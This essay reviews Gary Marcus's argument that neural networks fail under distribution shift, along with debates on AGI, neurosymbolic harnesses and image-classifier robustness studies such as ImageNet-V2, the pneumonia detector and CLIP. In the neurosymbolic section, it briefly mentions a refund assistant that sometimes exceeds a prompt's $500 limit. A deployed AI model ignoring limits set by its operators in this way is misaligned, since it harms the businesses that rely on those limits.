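In 1998 Marcus was writing about small networks and the human mind. Over the next quarter of a century he turned his result into an argument about AI in general. It has four steps:

1. A generally intelligent system must cope with situations unlike those it has met before.
2. Neural networks trained on examples fail on inputs far from those examples, because of the way they learn.
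3. More data and bigger networks do not remove this cause.
4. Neural networks alone will therefore not become generally intelligent, and developers must add operations over variables.

The last step's claim that networks alone are not enough follows from the earlier steps, but its claim that variables are needed does not, because something else might also supply what networks lack.

### How the claim grew

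Marcus makes the narrowest version of this argument in *Relations between Variables*, the 2001 chapter with the four-digit copying problem. He wrote that networks that spread one variable over several on-off input units and learn by backpropagation "cannot generalize one-to-one mappings outside the training space." He accepted that such a network can carry out a rule if it has the right weights. His only objection was that backpropagation would not find those weights from limited examples. He wrote that a system that generalises freely must be able to tell variables from their values, represent relationships between variables, assign a value to a variable, apply an operation to any value, and learn such relationships from examples.

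By 2018, Marcus was applying the claim to AI. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten problems with many-layered networks and concluded that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). One of his examples was a program that had learned to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall. The program failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. Marcus said he did not want to abandon deep learning.

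In his 2024 essay on outliers, Marcus extended the claim to all generative AI, which he expected to fail on anything "far enough from the space of trained examples." He noted that people now often call this problem distribution shift, and wrote that nobody could think AGI was close while there was "no general solution to the outlier problem." He told Hoffmann in 2025 that networks approximate functions without learning them, and that they have something like a long list of even numbers but not the meaning of "even number."

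In October 2025, Marcus wrote in *Game over. AGI is not imminent* that even reasoning models "still can't solve distribution shift", citing a puzzle study by Apple researchers. He was more cautious a year later in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), where he called OpenAI's new model impressive and said the key question was how robust its abilities were. After OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results that October, he acknowledged in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system behind them could be a real step towards AGI, or could have no generality outside mathematics.

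The 2001 claim covered a defined kind of network and function, so anyone could check it. The later claims matter much more but are harder to test.

### What general intelligence includes

In 2018 Marcus described AGI as the point at which machines show human-like flexibility on unfamiliar problems. If AGI means this, the first premise is true by definition, and anyone who rejects it must define AGI differently.

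According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put himself "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He expected AI to manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though with uneven ability. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI already existed, giving the example of an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. Marcus's first premise is false by Huang's standard, since one lucky success would be enough. Whether it holds by Brockman's standard depends on how many computer tasks are truly new.

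The same disagreement reached *Nature* in February 2026, when Chen and colleagues argued in an essay that AGI had arrived, partly because language models pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a reply. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accused Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They cited Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who in 2025 listed dependable generalisation beyond standard tests among the criteria for AGI.

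The reply's first argument is that developers train models for well-known tests, so high scores may not carry over to slightly different conditions. Its second is that a much simpler chat program, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting the judges' gullibility. This is a good reason to demand unfamiliar tests, though a model could still pass those.

The other argument is that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs of people and succeeded with photographs they had never seen, yet nobody takes this as evidence of flexible reasoning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues found that language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts where the people held back for lack of evidence. That finding is useful, but it came from comparing behaviour.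 If a difference in process never changed what a system could do, even in new situations, it is hard to see why it should count against the system's intelligence. We also judge one another mostly by behaviour.

Legg and Hutter's wording leaves another gap, because a range of environments can be broad without containing anything new. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play 57 Atari games but could not simply start playing a 58th. A system that had practised nearly everything people do at work might meet a definition based on breadth but not one based on novelty.

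People also fail on unfamiliar problems, so they may not meet the first premise themselves. Marcus's own book describes a 1996 experiment in which volunteers pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations. The volunteers learned to compensate at those locations, but compensated less and less for targets farther away. This pattern looks a lot like that of a network that works only near its training examples.

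Marcus concluded in *Relations between Variables* that people generalise freely in some areas and not in others, and that only experiments can show which. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he argues that people who master the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, find more robust solutions than language models do. Many people never master it, so the standard is what a person can do after learning, not what everyone can do at the first attempt. That seems fair, but applying it means giving people and machines the same problems, as Lake and Baroni did with their invented language.

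### How far is "far enough"?

In his original theory, Marcus defined the training space before the test, so he could predict which new numbers would cause errors. No comparable definition exists for a language model, which turns words into long lists of numbers and has usually learned from data that outsiders cannot inspect.

Multiplication shows how the meaning of "far" has changed. In the outliers essay, Marcus wrote that large multiplication problems are effectively outliers because no training set can include them all. Five-digit numbers alone form about 8.1 billion pairs. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed MathGLM, a network trained on 50 million arithmetic records. Even if every record had been a different product of two five-digit numbers, the training set would have covered only 0.6% of the pairs. Marcus remarked that a 70% success rate would be great for free throws in basketball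 but is terrible for multiplication.

But a product missing from the training data is still inside the training space in the 2001 sense. With that many examples, every digit has almost certainly appeared in every position, so the problem is a new combination of familiar values. The original theory did not rule out success on such inputs, and the errors may have another cause. Long multiplication of two five-digit numbers requires 25 products of single digits. A system that got each of these right 98.6% of the time, and made no other mistakes, would get only about 70% of the final answers right (0.986^25 ≈ 0.70). Those errors would come from unreliable steps, and they would occur on familiar inputs too.

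The cause Marcus gives has also become less certain. In 2024 he still blamed "localism", the separate training of each connection, which was clearly the cause in the copying experiment. But later experiments avoided the problem with shared weights and better encodings, and transformers, which apply the same weights at every position in the text, have both. The 1998 explanation therefore does not directly apply to today's models. For these models, the evidence for the second premise is their record of failures, including the persistent challenges in reliable symbolic reasoning that Belle and Marcus (2026) describe in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

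That evidence is useful only if researchers decide what counts as "far" before seeing the results. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, and no result could show that the second premise is false. Even if they fix a measure beforehand, such as the number of digits, the premise doesn't predict where a given model will fail. A model that handles 10 digits may fail at 20, and one that handles 20 may fail at 40, so no success could disprove the claim that a model must fail somewhere.

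### Whether more training is enough

Marcus made a concession on the third premise in 2018, when he wrote that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any technique besides deep learning. His objection was that real data are never infinite. So the disagreement is partly about how many of the situations that matter can be brought close to something in the training data.

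Developers can reasonably reply that they can widen the training distribution. Training on much of the web gives a model examples of sketches, cartoons, dialects and legal disputes, so it no longer needs to extrapolate to them. Developers can also have a model practise handling unfamiliar inputs, as Lake and Baroni did with new words. A reasoning model that has worked through many unfamiliar problems may have learned something about unfamiliar problems in general.

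In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, Marcus said he had been hearing for 25 years that "a little bit more data" would solve the problem, R&D World reported. New situations keep arising, and a model can be trained only on what has already happened or what its developers think of. In March 2025, 76% of 475 specialists surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

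His published examples have not held up well, however. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. His example was "schmister", an invented word for a sister aged over 10 and under 21. A person given the definition can immediately say who has one, and so can any current chatbot. He also doubted that the systems of the time could represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary", which language models now explain easily. And he cited Lake and Baroni's first results on SCAN, but GPT-3 later scored almost perfectly on SCAN's length split when given worked examples written by people. All three cases involved abstraction or the combining of familiar parts, for which he thought networks would need explicit variables.

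His defenders can answer that each example stood for a class of problems, and that developers may train on an example once it is famous. They can also say that pointing to new failures doesn't change the standard, which is whether a machine has the flexibility of a person. Nobody has an exact test of that, so any important human ability that is still missing is relevant.

But if whole classes of problems stay hard, it should be possible to build a test from one of them that models keep failing. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that were new to the models, looked like such a test when it appeared in March 2026, with a best score of 0.5%. Infobae reports that the best score had risen to 81.2% by November, with the same minimal software around the models. Developers had eight months to prepare for games of this type, so the result does not show that the models can handle any new game. Still, we would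 not expect such a rise if the difficulty were built into the method.

Critics' choice of examples is also a problem. An isolated screenshot of a failure found by trying many trick questions shows that a model can go wrong, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Whether the model is reliable enough depends on that rate and on the purpose, since one failure in a thousand is disastrous for some purposes and hardly matters for others.

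### Marcus's predictions

Forecasts test an argument better than examples collected afterwards, and Marcus has made quite a few. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that scaling would not lead to AGI, and in February 2025 he wrote in Fortune that "pure scaling" had failed to produce it. He has a good case if he meant that bigger networks and more text would not be enough by themselves, since companies later added reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and elaborate harnesses. But he was wrong if the "wall" meant that progress would stop.

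Marcus was also wrong about the business, or at least early. In the outliers essay, he wrote that an entire industry would collapse because people had not understood the problem, and that the bubble seemed about to deflate. More than two years later, neither has happened.

Marcus's most precise forecast is a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, drawn from Marcus's earlier essays about what would count as AGI. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's further prediction that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the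 end of 2025. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

At a software conference in 2026, Marcus said that the missing pieces would take at least a decade, according to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*. These include better models of the world, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to derive structured representations from raw data.

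### The neurosymbolic proposal

Marcus proposes addressing distribution shift with a neurosymbolic system, which combines a neural network with explicit rules, programs or logic. He compares the network to fast, automatic thinking and the symbolic part to slow, deliberate thinking.

Rules are attractive because they do not depend on familiarity. Infobae gives the example of an assistant that handles refunds. If a company tells the model in its prompt never to refund more than $500, the model will sometimes do it anyway. If the program that makes the payments contains the condition "amount ≤ 500", no request can get past it, however strange the wording. "Amount" is a variable in Marcus's sense. Similarly, a program that tests whether a plan obeys the rules of a puzzle works as well on a new puzzle as on an old one. A network can then propose solutions and the program can reject the bad ones,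 but only for problems where someone can write such a test.

Marcus reports an experiment at Tufts University that compared such a hybrid with vision-language-action models, which are relatives of language models that control robots. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the other models 34%. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not encountered before, it succeeded 78% of the time and the others never did. The experiment supports the proposal, but the task favoured the hybrid, because the Tower of Hanoi has a few exact rules and symbolic planners are designed for such problems. Most situations in which people show general intelligence lack exact rules.

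Some researchers who doubt language models reject this remedy. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in "the bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Marcus wrote in 2025 that Sutton had come to agree with his criticisms of language models. But Scientific American reports that Sutton also said adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". In the same article, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

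### Are coding agents already neurosymbolic?

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant. The code was for the harness, not the language model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to one file with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, some nested twelve deep. He wrote that this was classical symbolic AI and that Anthropic had done what he had been recommending for 25 years. In May, Marcus (2026) called the product's success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001". He has since counted code interpreters and other tools as symbolic too.

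There is good evidence that the surrounding software matters. OpenAI wanted one of its models always to answer in an exact format, and training alone got it to 93% on the company's test in 2024. It reached 100% when OpenAI added a program that made other formats impossible. Since September 2026, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 has scored models with two harnesses, a minimal one that is the same for all and one adapted to each company's memory features. Infobae gives the results for two models:

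| Model | Minimal harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% |

Marcus can also point out that the idea had opponents. They included Sutton, LeCun and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has described his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training. Marcus (2026) predicted that people would soon forget they had argued against symbolic tools.

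His description is now too broad, because it fits almost every AI system. Every neural network runs inside an ordinary program, including the one he trained in 1998, and every chatbot depends on a loop that picks the next token and feeds it back. If loops and conditions make a system neurosymbolic, nobody has ever built a purely neural one, and few people would dispute that networks alone are not enough. A person who uses a calculator is better at arithmetic, but we would not say that she has a new kind of mind. Belle and Marcus themselves call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church".

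The symbolic code in Claude Code mostly manages permissions, tools and memory, while the knowledge of programming is in the model. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model because the model no longer needs them. He said that most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, is security, permissions and automatic checks. On ARC-AGI-3, the minimal harness stayed the same while scores rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, so the gain came from better models.

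A hand-written harness meets the first four of Marcus's five requirements from 2001, as any computer program does. It does not meet the fifth, which is to learn relationships between variables from examples. Marcus's 1998 network could not do this either.

While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes about the state of each game and what the controls did. Marcus found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", and it comes close to the fifth requirement, because the model worked out the relationships from what it saw. But he had expected that backpropagation alone would never produce machinery for variables. Either way, he was right that symbols are useful. He was wrong that networks cannot learn to use them if Astra learned to make such notes through training, but right if OpenAI built in a symbolic component. OpenAI has not published enough to settle this,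 as Marcus complained at the time.

Marcus has also accused the companies of hiding their use of symbolic methods to protect a simple story for investors. That accusation is hard to defend, because Infobae notes that OpenAI published an article on "harness engineering" in February 2026, and that Google DeepMind and Amazon use the word "neurosymbolic" in public. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid the word "neurosymbolic", at least in the documents Infobae checked, and call the same work software engineering.

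If harnesses make today's agents neurosymbolic hybrids, Marcus's argument no longer gives a reason to think that they cannot become generally intelligent, because its premises are about neural networks alone. Marcus still thinks that they are far from general intelligence. In April he described neurosymbolic AI as only the start of a programme that also needs knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. By November he was calling the companies' additions "patches" and saying that the field had to start from scratch. He may be right, but the 1998 result cannot establish that, so he needs evidence that the hybrids themselves still break down on unfamiliar inputs.

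## Image classifiers on new photographs and in new hospitals

Distribution shift is easiest to measure in image recognition, where researchers share data and can run hundreds of existing models on each new test. Most of the tests build on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with about 1.3 million training images. By the late 2010s, the best classifiers were by some measures more accurate than people on ImageNet's own test images.

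### A second test set for ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this accuracy carried over to new photographs of the same kind. The researchers repeated ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, taking images from a similar period on the photo site Flickr. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given object. The researchers then drew ten images for each category, aiming for ones that workers selected about as often as the original images.

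Every model was less accurate on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44%. The loss equaled about five years of progress in the field.

Chance cannot explain the lower scores on the new test, because it moves a score by only about one point when there are 10,000 test images. Overuse of the old test is also an unlikely explanation. Researchers had tuned their models on the same images for almost a decade, so the models might have come to suit those images in particular. If so, the newest models, which had been through the most tuning, should have gained little on the new test. Instead, each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

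That leaves a difference between the images themselves. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, changing only the rule for choosing among them:

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
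| Take the ten most often selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The models' accuracy varied by 14 points across the three sets, even though all the photographs came from one website and the researchers had checked their labels. People may be less sensitive to such differences. In a small check with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images that the team had also rebuilt, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, even though the check used the images that the models misclassified most often.

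### Unusual poses and damaged pictures

Other tests change the images on purpose. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur or artificial weather to the original test photographs, and Recht and colleagues note that standard models are much less accurate on pictures altered this way. ObjectNet, from 2019, contains photographs of objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, isolated the effect of pose. They made pictures from 3D models of 51 kinds of object, such as violins and stretchers, showing each one without a background, both upright and rotated. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would score 50%. Five leading vision networks got 99.6% of the upright objects right but only 67.1% of the rotated ones. The best network, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images,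 got 70.1%. People with unlimited time got 98.9%.

The networks' errors often came from details. For example, they mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches. The test was a little unfair to the networks, since almost half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network had already got wrong. But they still averaged only 80% accuracy on the rest.

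People needed time to do so well. When the picture disappeared after 40 milliseconds, they got 69.8% of the rotated objects right, about the same as the networks, though they tended to fail on different pictures. These networks use the same amount of computation on every image, however difficult.

### The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well networks detect pneumonia when the X-rays come from different hospitals. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital group in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC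 of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

Researchers trained one network on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two places combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. On patients in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

This is possible because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2% of X-rays) than in the NIH data (1.2%). About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A program that gave every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score would rank 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73%, of the pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same place, and the program would get half of those right by chance. Its AUC would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a program and measured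 0.861.

The network could easily have done something similar. The team trained a second network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. Even without the token, most parts of an image were enough to identify the source.

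To find out whether pneumonia detectors use this information, Zech and colleagues put together five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each place and the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided between the two places:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two places | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
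| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

In Indiana, the networks ranked in exactly the opposite order from their ranking at the hospitals that supplied their training data. A developer who chose the network with the best test score would have chosen the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis.

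### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that shortcuts like this cause many failures of neural networks. The shortcuts also work on test data from the same source as the training data, so an ordinary test does not reveal them.

The researchers demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with this layout, but no better than chance when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned their positions instead. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Because all three rules fit the training data, only pictures on which the rules give different answers can show which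 one a network has learned.

Photographs contain many cues that networks can use as shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so some networks fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and some label an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep. Standard networks also rely heavily on texture, and may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colour of its walls, but experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint.

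A larger dataset does not necessarily help, because cows stand on grass in most photographs whether the dataset has a thousand or a billion of them. The type of network can make a difference. A convolutional network could not have learned the positions of the stars and moons, for much the same reason that one succeeded at copying odd numbers. But designers can rule out only the shortcuts they have thought of. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that two departments at Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers, which a network could tell apart with 100% accuracy.

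### Training on several sources at once

One remedy is to train on several sources and keep only the features that predict the answer in all of them. A metal token might be associated with pneumonia in some hospitals but not others, while signs of infection in the lungs should indicate it everywhere. Many algorithms use this idea. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, searches for an internal representation of the images for which the same classifier works best in every source. Domain-adversarial training adds a second network, which is trained to predict the source from the representation, and trains the first network to produce representations that make this impossible.

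*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such algorithms with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the sources. Its testbed, DomainBed, contained seven collections of images, one of which had photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each network on all but one of a collection's sources and tested it on the one left out. They gave every method the same type of network, the same random crops and colour changes, and 20 attempts at finding good settings. They trained 45,900 networks in all.

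Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best of the eight algorithms and 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation. On four standard collections, ordinary training beat the best results that other researchers had published for their special methods, which suggests that researchers had used ordinary training carelessly in earlier comparisons.

One collection consists of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and the right answer differs from source to source, so colour is a shortcut. When the researchers chose the settings without data from the new source, invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training both scored about 52%. When they used labelled examples from the new source to choose the settings, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could avoid the shortcut, but finding the right settings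 required information about the new source, which developers usually don't have. The impossibility theorems described earlier would lead us to expect this.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also asked whether anyone should expect a network to classify cartoons after training on photographs alone. They pointed out that the easiest solution in practice would be to collect some cartoons, and they called for more realistic tests. A few months later, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) published *WILDS*, a collection of shifts that occur in real use. It includes satellite images from later years than the training images, wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, and slides of breast cancer tissue from a new hospital.

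### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested over 3,000 models on three of the WILDS datasets and on many other shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on familiar data, using a scale that stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%. For most shifts the points formed a nearly straight line, although the theory described earlier would allow them to scatter widely. The fit had an R² of 0.996 for the second ImageNet test and 0.984 for the satellite images, where 1 would mean that every model was exactly on the line. A different design, longer training or more data from the same source only moved a model along the line.

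The line gives a fair way to compare models. For the second ImageNet test, Recht and colleagues found that, in percent,

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A classifier that scores 75% on the old test should therefore score about 63% on the new one. If its developers raise its score on the old test to 80%, its score on the new test should rise to about 69%, the same as for any other classifier that scores 80% on the old test. If a different classifier scores 75% on the old test and 70% on the new one, it is about 7 points above the line. Researchers call this excess its effective robustness.

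Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offered a simple model, which they did not claim to be the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s and each image has a difficulty t, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. If the difficulties also follow a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

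accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, μ rises and σ stays the same, so the number in the brackets falls by the same amount for every classifier. The published scores are roughly consistent with this. The number falls by 0.36 for the best classifier, by 0.31 for AlexNet, and by 0.32 for an older method without a neural network, whose score fell from 35.1% to 24.1%. On this account, the images in the second ImageNet test were somewhat harder for all the models, and the test did not expose a special weakness in any of them.

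This pattern has exceptions. On the tissue slides, networks that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals were anywhere from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate at the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can even reverse it, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on new data. The five pneumonia training sets are a clear example. A good test score is therefore a useful guide to performance on images that are merely harder, but it can be very misleading when the model relies on a shortcut.

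### CLIP and training on the web

The largest gain in effective robustness came from a change in training data. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, a user supplies one description per category, such as "a photo of a violin", and takes the one that best matches the image. CLIP therefore needs no training on ImageNet.

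Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list the scores of OpenAI's model and of a copy that other researchers trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of web images:

| Test | Contents | OpenAI's CLIP | LAION copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original test photographs | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Recht and colleagues' new photographs | 56.0% | 55.1% |
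| ObjectNet | Unusual positions and camera angles | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older network got wrong | 31.4% | 21.6% |

(These are scores for one of the smaller versions of CLIP. The last two tests cover only 200 of the 1,000 categories, so their scores are not directly comparable with the first.)

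OpenAI's model scores about 56% on ImageNet-V2, about 6 points above the 50% that the line predicts. It still scores 7 points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, but the line predicts a drop of 13. The difference is much larger for sketches. A classifier trained on ImageNet that scores 68% on ordinary photographs should score only about 14% on sketches.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including the amount of data, the use of text and the training method. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports experiments that varied these one at a time, and concludes that the choice of training data explains most of the gain and the other factors little or none. The two CLIPs in the table also suggest that the choice of data matters. They score similarly on ImageNet, but the LAION copy is 7 points better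 on sketches and 10 points worse on ImageNet-A.

The simplest possible explanation for the data's effect was that CLIP had trained on the test images or close matches to them. About 3% of the test sketches did have near-duplicates in LAION-400M. For each test sketch, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every training image that was more similar to the sketch than anything in ImageNet's training set. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. They then retrained CLIP from scratch, and its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 31 points above the line.

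Close matches were clearly not the main explanation, but removing them left many other drawings in the training set. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs and kept sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reports that the training set still contained some 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions even after the team had removed close matches to all six tests.

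For that second study, Mayilvahanan and several of the same colleagues removed the styles altogether. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained a classifier on most of these labels, and used it to find 57 million images that were almost certainly natural. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind. Then they trained CLIP on different sets of 57 million images:

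| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP's accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when its training data contained none. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained only on natural images stayed, on most rendition tests, at about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on a random sample of the same size.

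Both sides in the dispute over Marcus's argument can use this result, because more photographs did not help but adding renditions did. People have also usually seen thousands of drawings before they are tested. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point, and the more photographs a model had learned from, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy.

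### Which gaps have closed

For drawings, paintings and cartoons, the gap has closed where the training data includes enough of them. In the experiment above, the model trained on a random sample of the web was no worse on renditions than on photographs. The gap remains for styles missing from the training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests whether a model can combine a familiar object with a familiar style, such as by recognising a sketched dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. CLIP did this only weakly, and did worse than models trained on examples of the same objects in the same style.

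The design of the network may matter more than the earlier work on CLIP suggested. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced CLIP's usual image network with a different type, Mamba, and beat the best comparable transformer by an average of 2 points over five variants of ImageNet. But the new model averaged only 35.2%, whereas OpenAI's 2021 model would average almost 40% even if it scored zero on the one test missing from the table above. So far, better data have improved accuracy much more than better designs have.

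The best models now name the objects in blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted pictures as well as people do, as the LAION-C results described earlier showed. Tasks that require more than naming the object are harder. *RemoteShield* (2026), a paper on satellite images, cites several studies in which damaged pictures considerably impaired the reasoning of multimodal models (language models that also accept images). Other researchers are working on methods that let models adjust to unfamiliar images during use. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, which was developed using ImageNet-C and four related benchmarks as tests.

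The gap for unusual poses closed in 2024, at least for one family of models. Ollikka and colleagues gave their rotated objects to multimodal models as well:

| Model | Accuracy on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |

The researchers could not tell why Google's Gemini did so well. It may have been able to reconsider the picture in light of the two possible names, as people do, or its training data may have been different. A December 2025 comment under *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* cites the fall from 99.6% to 67.1% as evidence that AI models understand images poorly. Those figures cover only the five older vision networks, and Gemini scored within about a point of people in the same experiment. All of these models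 are now more than two years old, and since Gemini had already overcome the failure, it is weak evidence about newer models. Still, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may do much worse with unusual viewpoints, charts or medical images.

Medical image classifiers still perform worse on new data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, which covered a longer part of the pandemic.

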